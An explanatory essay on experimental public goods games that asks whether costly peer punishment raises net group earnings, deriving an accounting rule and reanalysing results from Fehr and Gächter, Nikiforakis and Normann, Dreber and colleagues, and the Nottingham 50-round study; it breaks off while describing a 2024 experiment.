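# Does peer punishment pay? Net group earnings as a test of enforcement among people and AI agents

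## How can we tell whether punishment between peers pays?

Peer punishment means paying to reduce the earnings of another member of one's group. Economists study it mostly in laboratory games where the group does best if everyone contributes to a common good, but each member does better by free riding, which means holding back while sharing in what the others contribute. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner reported in 1992 that people will pay to punish free riders. Their players met the same group repeatedly and could build reputations, so they might have punished in the hope of earning more later. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) prevented players from building reputations, and in some sessions reshuffled the groups after every round, but people still punished.

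Players usually contribute more once they can punish each other, but their group can still earn less than a similar group without punishment. Punishing costs both the punisher and the target money, and nobody receives what they lose. Researchers have argued for more than two decades about whether punishment leaves groups richer, and the question has come up again now that they let AI agents play the same games. It helps to decide what to add up, and over how many rounds, before looking at any results.

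### One round of the game

In the usual version of the public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round. Each decides how many to put into a group project, without knowing the others' choices, and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the tokens in the project by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the four. Each token in the project therefore returns 0.4 tokens to every player. Economists call this number the marginal per capita return, or MPCR.

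A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets 0.4 back, a private loss of 0.6. The four players together get 1.6, a net gain to the group of 0.6. The loss and the gain are equal only because of the parameters used here. For n players and an MPCR of a, Fehr and Gächter write the general condition as a < 1 < na. If a were above 1, contributors would get back more than they gave, and nobody would have a reason to free ride. If na were below 1, each contribution would reduce the group's total earnings.

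In the punishment stage, which follows the contributions, players see how much each of the others gave and can buy punishment points against them. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), a player could assign up to ten points to each other group member. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target, so the punishment effectiveness (the target's loss per token spent) was 3. Players decided simultaneously and never learned who had punished them. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) used the same prices. Its written instructions never mention punishment, only "points" that reduce another player's earnings.

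If all players cared only about their own money, and all knew this of each other, they would contribute nothing, with or without the option to punish. Nobody would buy a point in the last round, because it costs a token and no later round remains in which to earn it back. Everyone would foresee this, so the threat of punishment would be empty in the last round and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier round. Real players do buy points, so experiments can measure whether punishment pays.

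Suppose three players contribute all 20 of their tokens and the fourth contributes nothing. The project holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each player. Each contributor ends with 24, while the free rider, who kept the original 20, ends with 44. The group's total is 116 tokens. If the fourth player had also contributed 20, each player would have ended with 32, for a total of 128. Free riding earned the fourth player 12 extra tokens and cost each of the others 8.

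Now suppose the contributors can punish. Herrmann and colleagues ran their experiment in sixteen places. In Boston, players spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing a group member who had given 11 to 20 tokens less than they had. We round this up and assume that each contributor buys 3 points against the free rider.

| | Contributes | Has before punishment | Spends on points | Loses to points | Ends with |
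|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three contributors | 20 | 24 | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| The free rider | 0 | 44 | 0 | 27 | 17 |
| The group | 60 | 116 | 9 | 27 | 80 |

The group has 80 tokens left, the same total four players would hold if nobody had contributed or punished. The nine punishment points therefore wiped out everything the 60 contributed tokens had created. The free rider ended up with the least, but five points would have been enough to make free riding the worse choice, because they would have taken 15 tokens and free riding had gained only 12. The contributors assigned nine because they could not coordinate.

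One round is an unfair test because any benefit of punishing comes later. If the free rider contributes everything from then on, the group earns 128 tokens a round instead of 116 and recovers the lost 36 tokens in three rounds. This assumes that the contributors would have kept giving 20 tokens each to a group with an unpunished free rider. In experiments, contributions drift down towards zero without punishment, so a fair comparison has to account for that decline.

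### The accounting rule

The arithmetic of the example holds for any round. Let y be the endowment, k the cost of a point to the punisher and d the damage to the target. A player's earnings in a round are then

y − own contribution + a × total contributions − k × points given − d × points received.

Add this up over all n players. Each contributed token takes 1 from the player who gives it and returns a to each of the n players, so it adds na − 1 to the total. Each point comes up twice, once for the player who gives it and once for the player who receives it, and removes k + d. Dividing by n gives earnings per person:

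average earnings = y + (na − 1) × average contribution − (k + d) × average number of points.

In a group that cannot punish, the last term is zero. Subtract that group's earnings from those of a group that can punish, and the endowment drops out:

change in earnings per person = (na − 1) × change in average contribution − (k + d) × average number of points.

This is the net efficiency of punishment per person. It is arithmetic and assumes no theory of behaviour, so it holds whatever made the players give or punish.

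With the usual parameters, each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total earnings, and each punishment point destroys 4. A point therefore has to lead to about 6.7 extra contributed tokens (4 divided by 0.6), a third of one player's endowment, for the group to break even. The most that punishment can achieve is to move a group from no contributions to full contributions, which is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12 tokens per person per round. Using 3 points per person per round cancels this gain. The possible gain is smaller for groups that would cooperate more without punishment. If a group would contribute half its tokens anyway, the most it can gain is 6 tokens per person per round, which 1.5 points per person cancel.

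We can check the rule against data from Engelmann and Nikiforakis, who had ten groups play 30 rounds without punishment and another ten play 30 rounds with one anonymous punishment stage per round. Players contributed an average of 5.17 tokens without punishment. With it, they contributed 13.54 and assigned 0.63 punishment points each per round. The rule gives an earnings gain of 0.6 × 8.37 − 4 × 0.63 = 2.50 tokens. The observed gain was 2.52, and the difference is due to rounding.

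Prices varied in Fehr and Gächter's design. Each point removed 10 percent of what the target had earned in the contribution stage, and the punisher's price rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. One point would take 4.4 tokens from the free rider in the worked example and 2.4 from a contributor. The rule still holds if we replace (k + d) × points with the tokens actually destroyed, but the break-even figure of 6.7 no longer applies. This is a reason for some caution when comparing "points" between experiments.

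### Why the number of rounds matters

Punishment tends to cost most at the beginning, when there are free riders to punish, and any benefits come later. Whether it pays can therefore depend entirely on the horizon, meaning the number of rounds over which the same group interacts and we add up its earnings.

The numbers in this example are invented to show the mechanism. In rounds 1 to 5, the option to punish raises the average contribution by 4 tokens, and players assign 1.5 punishment points each. The net effect is 0.6 × 4 − 4 × 1.5 = −3.6 tokens per person per round. From round 6 on, the option raises the average contribution by 8 tokens, and players assign 0.8 points each, so the net effect is 0.6 × 8 − 4 × 0.8 = +1.6 tokens per person per round.

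| Rounds played (invented example) | Total gain or loss per person, in tokens |
|---|---|
| 5 | −18.0 |
| 10 | −10.0 |
| 16 | −0.4 |
| 17 | +1.2 |
| 30 | +22.0 |
| 50 | +54.0 |

The measured effect of punishment on group earnings depends on how long the experiment runs. Even when the behaviour is the same, an experimenter who stops after 10 rounds reports a loss of a token per person per round, while one who stops after 50 reports a gain of about the same size.

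In the example, the group with punishment earns more in each round from round 6 onward, but its total earnings lag behind until round 17. Fehr and Gächter's main measure of payoffs compares earnings round by round. They took the difference in average group earnings between the two conditions in each period and divided it by earnings without punishment. In groups that stayed together, this "relative payoff gain" was negative at first and positive from period 4 onward. That trend is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the groups had made up their early losses.

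The real groups in Engelmann and Nikiforakis's experiment followed the same general path as the invented ones. The option to punish raised earnings by only 0.02 tokens per person per round in the first 15 rounds, but by about 5 in the last 15. By the accounting rule, applied to the groups' averages, the fall in punishment from 0.96 points per person to 0.29 saved about 2.7 tokens. The gap in contributions between groups with and without punishment also widened by 3.9 tokens, which added another 2.3. More than a third of that widening came from falling contributions in the groups *without* punishment, so part of the late gain reflects their decline rather than an improvement in the groups that could punish.

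The last rounds of a ten-round experiment can't simply be extended to fifty on paper, because the length of the game changes how people play as well as how many rounds of earnings are counted. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite earlier evidence that people who expect a long interaction become more forward-looking. My invented players do not know when the game will end, though real ones usually do. No single horizon is correct in general. It should match the group being studied, so a crew hired for an afternoon needs a shorter one than a village that shares a well.

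### Normalised efficiency

Tokens are a poor unit for comparing games with different parameters. The traditional remedy is to divide a group's earnings by what it would have earned under full cooperation. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, point out a defect in this. In a game that doubles contributions, a group in which nobody contributes scores 0.5. In a game that quadruples them, a group behaving in exactly the same way scores 0.25. They therefore use a scale with two fixed ends:

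normalised efficiency = (group earnings − earnings if all free ride) ÷ (earnings if all cooperate − earnings if all free ride).

Both benchmarks assume that nobody punishes. In the usual four-player game, a group earns 80 tokens and scores 0 if everyone free rides, and it earns 128 and scores 1 if everyone cooperates fully. The group with one free rider scored (116 − 80) ÷ (128 − 80) = 0.75 before the punishment stage and 0 after it.

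The score can fall below 0 because 0 marks a group that creates nothing, and a group that punishes can also destroy part of its endowment. If nobody contributes and each player receives one punishment point, the group ends with 64 tokens and scores −0.33. For the usual parameters, the score equals the share of the endowment that players contribute minus a third of the number of points per person. The score can exceed 1 if players can also reward one another and a reward is worth more to the receiver than it costs the giver. If the experimenter multiplies contributions by exactly 1, the two benchmarks are equal and the score is undefined. Alsobay and colleagues had to drop six such games.

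Percentage changes on this scale can mislead. In Engelmann and Nikiforakis's experiment, average earnings were 23.10 tokens without punishment and 25.62 with it, an increase of 11 percent. In normalised efficiency, the same groups go from 0.26 to 0.47, an increase of about 81 percent. Both figures are correct, but the second leaves out the 20 tokens that everyone receives regardless of what they do, so it measures the increase against only the 3.10 tokens that cooperation had added without punishment. It is safer to quote the difference in points on the scale. In the usual game, 0.1 points is 1.2 tokens per person per round.

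### What the sum leaves out

Total earnings don't show how gains and losses are distributed, so the total can be positive even when some members are worse off. In the worked example, the contributors paid 3 tokens each and the free rider lost 27, and the sum treats all 36 alike. Fehr and Gächter separately examined the earnings of free riders, whom they defined as players who had contributed nothing in more than five of the ten rounds without punishment. With punishment, these players earned 16 percent less in groups that stayed together and 24 percent less in groups that changed every round, partly because others punished them and partly because they now contributed much more. The accounting rule can't settle whether this loss matters. Someone who thinks free riders had no claim to their extra earnings will not mind it, or will even count it as a benefit, while someone who cares about the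 worst-off player might mind it a good deal.

The sum also leaves out what players feel. Engelmann and Nikiforakis note that people who spend tokens on punishing presumably get something out of it, or they would keep the tokens, and that a punished player may feel abused and so lose more than the 3 tokens. They still count only money, as most of the literature does, because measuring the rest would mean guessing at people's utility functions. This is a reasonable convention for comparing experiments, but it is weaker as a measure of welfare, and it isn't clear whether the omission makes punishment look better or worse than it is.

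The threat of punishment can raise contributions even when nobody carries it out. Fehr and Gächter had some groups play ten rounds without punishment and then ten with it. Contributions jumped in the first round with punishment, before anyone had had a chance to punish. A fresh start can lift contributions a little by itself, but in all six of the fixed groups that played in this order, contributions rose above their level in round 1, when the players had also been starting fresh. The number of punishment points assigned does not reflect this effect. At the extreme, punishment works best in a group where nobody ever uses it. Bryner, in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, quotes Gächter on a 50-round version of the game: "So punishment just works as a threat." The accounting rule includes the extra contributions as long as the comparison is with groups that have no option to punish.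 Measuring only what each actual punishment achieved would miss them.

### Three comparisons that can give different answers

"Does punishment pay?" can mean that a group with the option to punish earns more than a group without it, that the person who punishes recovers the money they spent on punishing, or that a particular act of punishment does more good than harm. One of these can be true when another is false, and some of the confusion in the literature comes from switching between them.

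Comparing group earnings requires groups that differ only in whether their members can punish. Alsobay and colleagues compared such pairs, matching group size, number of rounds, MPCR and other parameters, and found effects ranging from a large loss to a large gain depending on the setting. Because this method compares whole games, it includes the effects of the threat, the punishments, any revenge, and anything else that results from allowing punishment. It is therefore the relevant comparison for deciding whether a group should let its members punish.

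Whether punishment pays for the punisher depends on whether the group stays together. When groups change after every round, it doesn't, and punishers know that if they reform a free rider, only other people will benefit (Sigmund 2007). In a group that stays together, some of the benefit comes back to the punisher, and Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, works out when it covers the cost. He assumes that free riders respond to money, so that each token they lose to punishment leads them to spend one more token, net, on contributing. In the usual four-player game (he uses slightly different numbers), a punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the free rider. Contributing a token costs 0.6 tokens net, so one point would bring 5 extra contributed tokens over the remaining rounds. Each of these returns 0.4 tokens to the punisher, who gets back 2 tokens for the 1 spent,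 provided that enough rounds remain and the free rider is not already contributing everything.

Under the accounting rule, the same 5 tokens leave the group 1 token worse off, because contributing them adds 3 to the total and the punishment point destroyed 4. The punisher gains 1 token and the two bystanders gain 2 each, but the target loses 6, 3 from the punishment and 3 from contributing. In general, a point benefits the punisher if it brings in more than 2.5 extra tokens of contributions, but it benefits the group only if it brings in more than 6.7. Between those thresholds, a self-interested player has a good reason to punish even though it makes the group poorer. The bystanders also gain more than the punisher, so each player would rather somebody else did the punishing.

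The effect of a single punishment is best judged by what the target does next. Fehr and Gächter counted 125 cases in fixed groups where a player who had contributed less than their full allotment was punished. In 89 percent of them the player gave more in the following round, and the average increase was 4.6 tokens. In the reshuffled groups, the player gave more in 78 percent of 368 cases, and the average increase was 3.8 tokens. Contributing an extra 4.6 tokens raises the total earnings of a group of four by about 2.8 tokens a round for as long as the increase lasts. At the usual prices, that would cover the cost of one punishment point by the second round, but the cost of the nine points in the worked example only by the fourteenth.

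However, these figures only compare what players gave before and after being punished, and a player who has just given very little may well give more next time anyway. The increase also depends on who is punished, since a player punished for contributing has no reason to contribute more. On the other hand, the figures leave out anything people might learn from seeing others punished. Players in Fehr and Gächter's design could not learn this way, because they saw only the punishment points they gave and the total they received.

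## Does punishment raise group earnings in short interactions?

Many early experiments on peer punishment ran for ten rounds or fewer, and in most of these, punishment did not raise group earnings. Dreber, Rand and colleagues reviewed eight earlier experiments in *Winners Don't Punish* (2008). By their count, the option to punish lowered average earnings in four, made no significant difference in three, and raised earnings in one. Higher contributions don't reliably indicate higher earnings, because contributions also rose in experiments where earnings fell. Earnings seem to depend more on whether players stay in the same group and how much each token spent on punishment reduces the target's earnings.

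### Fixed groups and changing groups

Fehr and Gächter put 40 players in fixed groups and 72 in groups that changed every round. Everyone played ten rounds with the option to punish and ten without, and some played the punishment rounds first.

| | Groups that stayed together | Groups that changed every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution without punishment | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Average contribution with punishment | 17.0 | 11.5 |
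| Effect of the option on earnings in round 1 | about −40% | about −40% |
| First round in which the option raised earnings | 4 | 9 |
| Effect of the option on earnings in round 10 | about +20% | about +10% |

The changing groups must have lost money over the ten rounds, because they lost money in eight of them, including a very large loss in the first, and gained in only two. The fixed groups lost money in three rounds and gained in seven, so their total could have been either a gain or a loss.

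In round 10, punishment was still destroying roughly half of what the extra contributions created in the fixed groups. These groups contributed 18.2 tokens per person with punishment and 3.2 without. Each contributed token produced a group gain of 0.6 tokens, so the difference should have raised earnings by 9 tokens per person, or about 41 percent. The actual gain was about 20 percent. The same calculation for the changing groups shows a loss of about two thirds. Neither kind of group had reached the point where the threat of punishment could sustain contributions without actual punishment.

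The changing groups probably took longer to break even because their members never settled on how much each person should give. In the fixed groups, 82.5 percent of players contributed everything in the last round. In the changing groups, contributions ranged over the whole scale, and only 14 percent of players chose the most common amount, 15 tokens. People who meet new partners every round have no shared history to go by, so someone nearly always looks like a free rider to someone else.

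Players in the reshuffled groups could meet the same person again by chance, and this may have been why they punished. Fehr and Gächter therefore ran two more sessions, of six rounds per condition, in which nobody met anyone twice. Contributions were not significantly different from those in the ordinary reshuffled groups.

The same two economists published a second experiment in 2002 with the usual punishment prices. It again had six rounds in each condition, and participants never met the same person twice. Contributions rose, but Dreber and colleagues list this experiment among the four in which average earnings fell. This is consistent with the 2000 results, in which reshuffled groups did not earn more with punishment than without it in any round before the ninth.

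### How much damage a token does

The only gain on Dreber's list comes from Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*. They ran the usual four-player game in London for ten rounds, keeping the same groups throughout, and varied only the effectiveness of punishment. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and took 1, 2, 3 or 4 tokens from the target, depending on the condition. Six groups played at each level, and another six played without punishment.

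The published data include each group's average contributions and earnings and the number of points players bought, so we can apply the accounting rule to each condition. Except in the first column, the table's figures are tokens or points per person per round. Changes are relative to the groups without punishment, which contributed 4.69 tokens and earned 22.81.

| Effectiveness | Contribution | Gain from extra contributions | Points bought | Loss from punishment | Net change in earnings |
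|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.05 | 2.02 | 1.25 | 2.50 | −0.48 |
| 2 | 11.83 | 4.28 | 1.07 | 3.20 | +1.09 |
| 3 | 15.87 | 6.71 | 0.84 | 3.37 | +3.34 |
| 4 | 17.03 | 7.40 | 0.43 | 2.13 | +5.28 |

Punishment caused the smallest total loss at the highest effectiveness because players used it less. They bought 300 points in total at an effectiveness of 1 and only 102 at an effectiveness of 4. Contributions also rose with each increase in effectiveness, so groups with the harshest punishment gained from both higher contributions and smaller losses.

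Earnings rose within the session at an effectiveness of 3 or 4, and these are the only two gains that are statistically distinguishable from zero. The gain at 2 is small enough to be chance, and at 1 the groups lost a little. The time path has the same shape as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Here is the net change in earnings for each half of the game:

| Effectiveness | Rounds 1 to 5 | Rounds 6 to 10 | When total earnings overtook those of groups without punishment |
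|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.58 | +1.62 | Not within ten rounds |
| 2 | −1.95 | +4.13 | Round 9 |
| 3 | −1.33 | +8.01 | Round 7 |
| 4 | +2.59 | +7.97 | Round 4 |

The early losses happened because players who could punish did so from round 1, when contributions did not differ significantly between the conditions with and without punishment. Part of the later gain comes from falling contributions in the comparison groups, where the average was only 1.87 tokens in the second half.

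With six groups per condition, a few unusual groups can change an average substantially. At an effectiveness of 2, one group contributed 19.33 tokens per person and earned 29.05. Another contributed 10.53 and earned 19.12, less than the 20 tokens each member would have had if everyone had kept their tokens and punished no one.

There is also direct evidence against relying too heavily on the London gain of 3.34 tokens at an effectiveness of 3. Engelmann and Nikiforakis used the same game and prices in a 30-round experiment in Melbourne, and in the first 15 rounds the option to punish raised earnings by practically nothing. Punishment destroyed similar amounts in the two cities, 3.4 tokens per person per round in London and 3.8 in Melbourne, but the option to punish raised contributions by 11.2 tokens in London and only 6.4 in Melbourne. The subjects were different, and the longer game may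 have changed how people played, so the two results don't contradict each other. But six or ten groups are evidently too few to estimate the effect of punishment in a short stretch of the standard game to within a few tokens.

Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite the London experiment among their evidence that groups often earn less when they can punish. Its results fit that claim at the lowest effectiveness of punishment, but not in the upper half of the table.

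Egas and Riedl (2005), in *The Economics of Altruistic Punishment and the Demise of Cooperation*, also varied the cost and damage of punishment, with players who never met the same people twice. According to Ambrus and Greiner, in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, the ratio of the punisher's cost to the target's loss was 3 to 1, 1 to 1 or 1 to 3, so at the highest price a player gave up 3 tokens to remove 1 from the target. Earnings were lowest where punishment did promote cooperation, the reverse of the London result, in which the conditions with the highest contributions also had the highest earnings.

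In both experiments, spending 1 token on punishment took 3 from the target, so price alone can't explain the disagreement. Fixed groups are a likely explanation, because they broke even much sooner than changing groups in Fehr and Gächter's data, though the subjects and other details differed too. Price does help explain the result from Sefton, Shupp and Walker, which is also on Dreber's list. As Nikiforakis and Normann point out, that experiment used an effectiveness of 1, meaning each token spent took only 1 from the target, and the London groups also lost money at that price.

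### A prisoner's dilemma with a third option

The new experiment that Dreber and colleagues report in the same paper is probably the best-known evidence against peer punishment. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is in effect a two-player public goods game. Both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. The subjects were 104 students from colleges and universities around Boston.

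Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 2 units in one version of the game, or 3 in another. Defecting earned 1 unit and took 1 from the partner. In two of the four sessions, players could also choose in any round to punish, which cost 1 unit and took 4 from the partner. There was no separate punishment stage, so a player who punished could not cooperate or defect in that round.

After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner, so an interaction was expected to last about four rounds. The longest lasted nine. When an interaction ended, players moved on to a new partner and knew nothing about that person's past. The average subject had 24 partners and played 79 rounds. Within an interaction, each player saw what the other had done, so players could counter-punish, which they could not do in the experiments described above.

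The option to punish made people more cooperative. In the version with the smaller benefit, the share of cooperative choices rose from 21.2 to 52.4 percent, and 7.6 percent of choices were punishments. In the version with the larger benefit, cooperation rose from 43.0 to 59.7 percent, and 5.8 percent of choices were punishments. Average payoffs did not change significantly in either version.

A little punishment can cancel the gains from much more cooperation because each punishment destroys 5 units, while a cooperative choice adds only 1 unit to the pair's total in the first version and 2 in the second. Defection moves a unit from one player to the other and leaves the total unchanged. In the first version, average earnings per choice were therefore 0.21 units without punishment and 0.524 − 5 × 0.076 = 0.14 with it. In the second, they were 0.86 without and 2 × 0.597 − 5 × 0.058 = 0.90 with.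 One unit was worth 10 cents, so over 79 rounds the option to punish cost the average player about 50 cents in the first version and brought in about 35 cents in the second.

These differences are small, but the experiment was poorly suited to detecting larger ones. Each of the four conditions had only one session, in which about 26 people met one another repeatedly, so a few aggressive players could have affected everyone's earnings. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the true difference is zero. It is better evidence that punishment did not greatly raise earnings even at an effectiveness of 4, which the researchers chose because earlier work found it especially good at promoting cooperation.

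The paper's title refers to a comparison between individuals. Players who punished more earned clearly less, while how often they cooperated or defected had no detectable relation to their earnings. In the version with the smaller benefit, the five highest earners never punished. Players near the bottom of the ranking punished most. Successful players tended to respond to defection with defection and otherwise to cooperate, much like tit for tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. Unsuccessful players tended to respond to defection with punishment. Dreber and colleagues conclude that punishing is "maladaptive" in games of this kind and suggest that people may have evolved the habit for other purposes, such as establishing dominance.

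### Did punishing make the low earners poor?

The commentary *Punisher pays* (Milinski and Rockenbach, 2008) calls this an evolutionary puzzle, because punishers perish while those who never punished benefit most. If punishing caused the low earnings, it is hard to see how the tendency to punish could have survived. However, the correlation reflects several things, and only some of them are effects of punishing.

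Punishing certainly causes part of the loss. Under the rules of the game, a player who answers a defection with punishment pays 1 unit, while one who answers with defection receives 1, so punishing always leaves the player 2 units worse off in that round. It remains unclear whether the partner's later behaviour makes up for this.

Bad luck alone could produce the same pattern, because someone who meets a run of defectors will earn little and have more occasions to punish. To address this, Dreber and colleagues looked only at what players did immediately after a partner defected. Those who punished more often at that point still earned less, so having more occasions to punish can't fully explain the pattern.

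But their check treats all defections alike. Suppose one player's partner defects once and then goes back to cooperating, while another's defects four times in a row. The second player is more likely to lose patience and punish, and would have earned less even without punishing. Having 24 partners evens out some of this luck, though not necessarily all of it.

Players who punish may also differ from other players in ways that lower their earnings. The paper shows one game in which a player punishes without provocation and destroys a cooperative relationship, and another in which mutual punishment leaves both sides badly off. A quick-tempered player might do poorly with or without the option to punish. Removing the option would then raise that player's earnings by less than the correlation suggests.

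The most serious difficulty is that people who never punish can profit when others do, like the bystanders in Roberts's analysis. In Dreber's experiment, about half of all choices, or more, were cooperative in the winners' sessions, compared with 21 and 43 percent in the sessions without punishment. If this higher cooperation depended on somebody being willing to punish, the winners owed part of their success to the losers' punishing, and would have earned less had everyone followed the winners' example. Comparing individuals within the same session can't detect this, because they all benefited from the threat of punishment.

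To measure how punishing affects the punisher's earnings, an experimenter would have to vary it independently of temperament and luck, for example by giving the option to punish only to some randomly chosen players. The comparison between sessions with and without the option is small, but it is better evidence on group earnings because it doesn't depend on who chose to punish.

The winners' strategy also may not carry over well to larger groups. In a pair, a player can retaliate against a defector by defecting in return, so punishment points aren't needed to single anyone out. In a group of four, a contributor who holds back tokens in protest hurts the other contributors as much as the free rider, and may set off the decline in contributions that punishment is supposed to prevent. Punishment points let a player target one person in the group.

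### Are ten rounds enough?

Dreber and colleagues allow that punishment might raise earnings in longer experiments, and Gächter, Renner and Sefton argued for this possibility the same year. According to Engelmann and Nikiforakis, their argument was that earnings in the short experiments were often lower with punishment but tended to rise over the rounds, so the experiments might have ended before the benefits appeared. Gächter and his colleagues tested this with a 50-round game, and Ambrus and Greiner put the period in which punishment cost more than it brought in at roughly the first ten rounds. If that is typical, short experiments usually cover just the rounds in which groups lose money.

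The London data support the argument for effective punishment. At an effectiveness of 3, contributions rose over the session, and the groups were ahead by 8 tokens per person per round in the second half. A few more rounds probably would not have reversed that.

Extrapolation is much less reliable at an effectiveness of 1. After ten rounds, these groups were 4.8 tokens per person behind the groups without punishment. They had been catching up by 1.6 tokens a round in the second half, and at that rate would have broken even in round 13. But their contributions were still declining, while contributions in the groups without punishment were already so low that they could hardly fall further. The advantage might therefore have shrunk before they caught up. Nikiforakis and Normann say that a longer game would favour punishment *if* the second half of theirs represents a steady state.

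The last round also carries a lot of weight in a short game with a known end. In London, contributions dropped in round 10, and at effectiveness levels of 2, 3 and 4 the players responded with more punishment than in any other round of the second half. A last-round spike like this affects a tenth of the rounds in a 10-round game, but would affect only a fiftieth in a 50-round game.

For people who will meet only a few times, the short-run result is still the relevant one. Punishment at the usual prices lowered net group earnings when players were reshuffled.

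## Does punishment raise group earnings in long interactions?

*The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) reports a test of a longer game. According to Yong (2008), in *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, 207 people played in fixed groups of three. Some groups played 10 rounds and others 50, and at each length some groups could punish and others could not. The players knew how long their game would last.

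Each player again received 20 tokens a round, and a punishment point again cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. With three players and an MPCR of 0.5, each contributed token added 0.5 tokens to the group's total, compared with 0.6 in the four-player game. Each punishment point therefore had to raise contributions by 8 tokens to offset the 4 tokens it removed, slightly more than in the four-player game. Full cooperation raised earnings by 10 tokens per person per round instead of 12.

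Yong gives the effects of the option to punish on contributions and net earnings. The other rows are calculated from the accounting rule. All figures are per person per round.

| | 10-round game | 50-round game |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens contributed | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Gain from extra contributions | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Net change in earnings | −4.7 | about +3 |
| Tokens destroyed by punishment | 6.5 | about 1.8 |
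| Punishment points bought | 1.6 | about 0.45 |

Over the whole game, each player lost 47 tokens in the short version and gained about 150 in the long one. The difference is nearly 8 tokens per round. Higher contributions explain only 3 of those tokens, and much lower spending on punishment explains the rest.

The short game went unusually badly, though. Nikiforakis and Normann's London groups also stayed together for ten rounds and paid the same price for punishment, yet they gained 3.3 tokens per person per round. They bought about half as many punishment points and raised their contributions three times as much. The Nottingham groups needed 50 rounds to reach an average gain that the London groups reached in ten, so length may not explain the whole contrast between the two Nottingham games. The comparison between the two sets of 50-round groups is better evidence because it doesn't depend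 on how the short games went.

### How the threat becomes cheap

*In the lab and the field* (Gächter 2012), a commentary on Guala's *Reciprocity*, describes how behavior changed over the 50-round games, which had 17 groups in each condition. Without punishment, average contributions fell from 9.5 tokens in the first round to 3.7 in the last. When players could punish, contributions rose quickly and averaged 17.6 tokens in the second half of the game, compared with 6.4 in the groups without punishment. Each player had two chances to punish per round, one for each partner. Players used 14.2 percent of these chances in the first half and 5.1 percent in the second.

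The process seems to go roughly like this. Some players start by free riding, and their partners pay to punish them. The players then learn that someone in the group will spend money on punishment, which they could not know beforehand. Keeping all 20 tokens saves a player 10 tokens net, so four punishment points are enough to make free riding the worse choice. The free riders begin to contribute and their partners punish less and less, but the threat remains without anyone having to pay for it.

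Gächter describes the group with the median level of contributions, whose members punished one another about 30 times, all within the first 18 rounds. From round 19 onward, everyone contributed everything and nobody punished anyone.

We estimate that the 30 acts of punishment in this group cost each member roughly 90 tokens. Players in all 17 groups punished a total of 493 times, which, together with the losses in the table, implies that an average act destroyed about 9 tokens. In the remaining 32 rounds, each member earned 30 tokens a round, about 7 more than the average player in a group without punishment. Over those rounds, the difference adds up to more than 200 tokens per member.

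The groups that contributed less also punished more, and in the second half of the game the rankings by contribution and by punishment were nearly opposite (a rank correlation of −0.93). Some groups were evidently still punishing late in the game without having achieved much cooperation. For them, a longer game may only have meant more rounds of losses.

The same mechanism makes punishment hard to study outside the laboratory. Guala argued that there is no evidence that small egalitarian societies enforce cooperation through costly punishment. Gächter replied that punishment should be rare wherever it works. This is a fair reply, but punishment would also be rare in a society that cooperates for another reason. The experiment can distinguish the two cases because it includes groups that cannot punish. Field researchers seldom have such groups, and Gächter suggests that they study the punishment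 people expect for breaking a rule as well as the punishment researchers can observe.

Peer punishment can also enforce a bad rule. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* adapts the 2008 design to a game in which contributing is wasteful, to test whether players would enforce contributions there too. In such a game, a threat of punishment that makes everyone contribute lowers group earnings even if nobody is ever punished.

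### The last round

According to Yong, average earnings fell massively in round 50, the final round. Players can still punish after the last contribution, so anyone who free rides in that round is counting on the others not to pay for a punishment that can no longer earn them anything. Some players did pay to punish, and in *The benefits of punishment*, a University of Nottingham press release, Sefton suggests that they were "punishing for an emotional reason". The missing contributions and the punishment both reduced the group's earnings.

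As in London, a bad last round lowers the average of a 10-round game far more than that of a 50-round game. According to Yong, Gächter thinks the end of the experiment doesn't reflect real interactions very well. That seems right for neighbours whose relationship has no set end date. But a project team with a fixed deadline does have a last round, which should count towards its total earnings. If experimenters report average earnings both with and without the last round, readers can choose the figure that fits their case.

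### Did the long game start differently?

Yong reports that even in the first ten rounds, players who could punish and expected 50 rounds contributed more, punished more lightly and earned more than players who expected only 10.

Punishers spent less at the start of a long game, even though they had more rounds in which to recover the cost, and it isn't obvious why. I suspect the main reason was the behavior of would-be free riders. Someone who is about to spend 50 rounds with the same two partners has more to lose by angering them in the first round. If fewer people free ride from the start, there is less to punish.

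The gain of about 3 tokens therefore applies to groups that *expect* to stay together. A group that expected only ten rounds but then played another forty might do worse, because it would have started with the heavier punishment of the short game. None of the four Nottingham conditions tested this, since every group played for as long as it had expected to.

### Later experiments with long games

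Engelmann and Nikiforakis modelled the standard condition of their Melbourne experiment on the Nottingham one. They chose 30 rounds because the 2008 data suggested this would be long enough for the benefits of punishment to outweigh its costs. With so few groups, the overall gain in earnings was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), but the gain in the second half was (p = 0.03).

A larger experiment had a less favourable result. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024) had 224 students at the University of Guelph in Canada play 40 rounds in 56 fixed groups of four. The contribution stage was the usual one, and the students did not know how many rounds they would play.

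After each contribution stage, players in 16 groups could pay to punish each other. Each token spent removed 10 percent of the target's earnings for the round, which at typical earnings is close to the usual 3 tokens. Players in 14 other groups could send each other disapproval points, which cost the sender nothing and did not reduce the target's earnings ("public disapproval"). In another 14 groups, players rated their disapproval but no one else saw the ratings ("private disapproval"). The remaining 12 groups had no way to respond.

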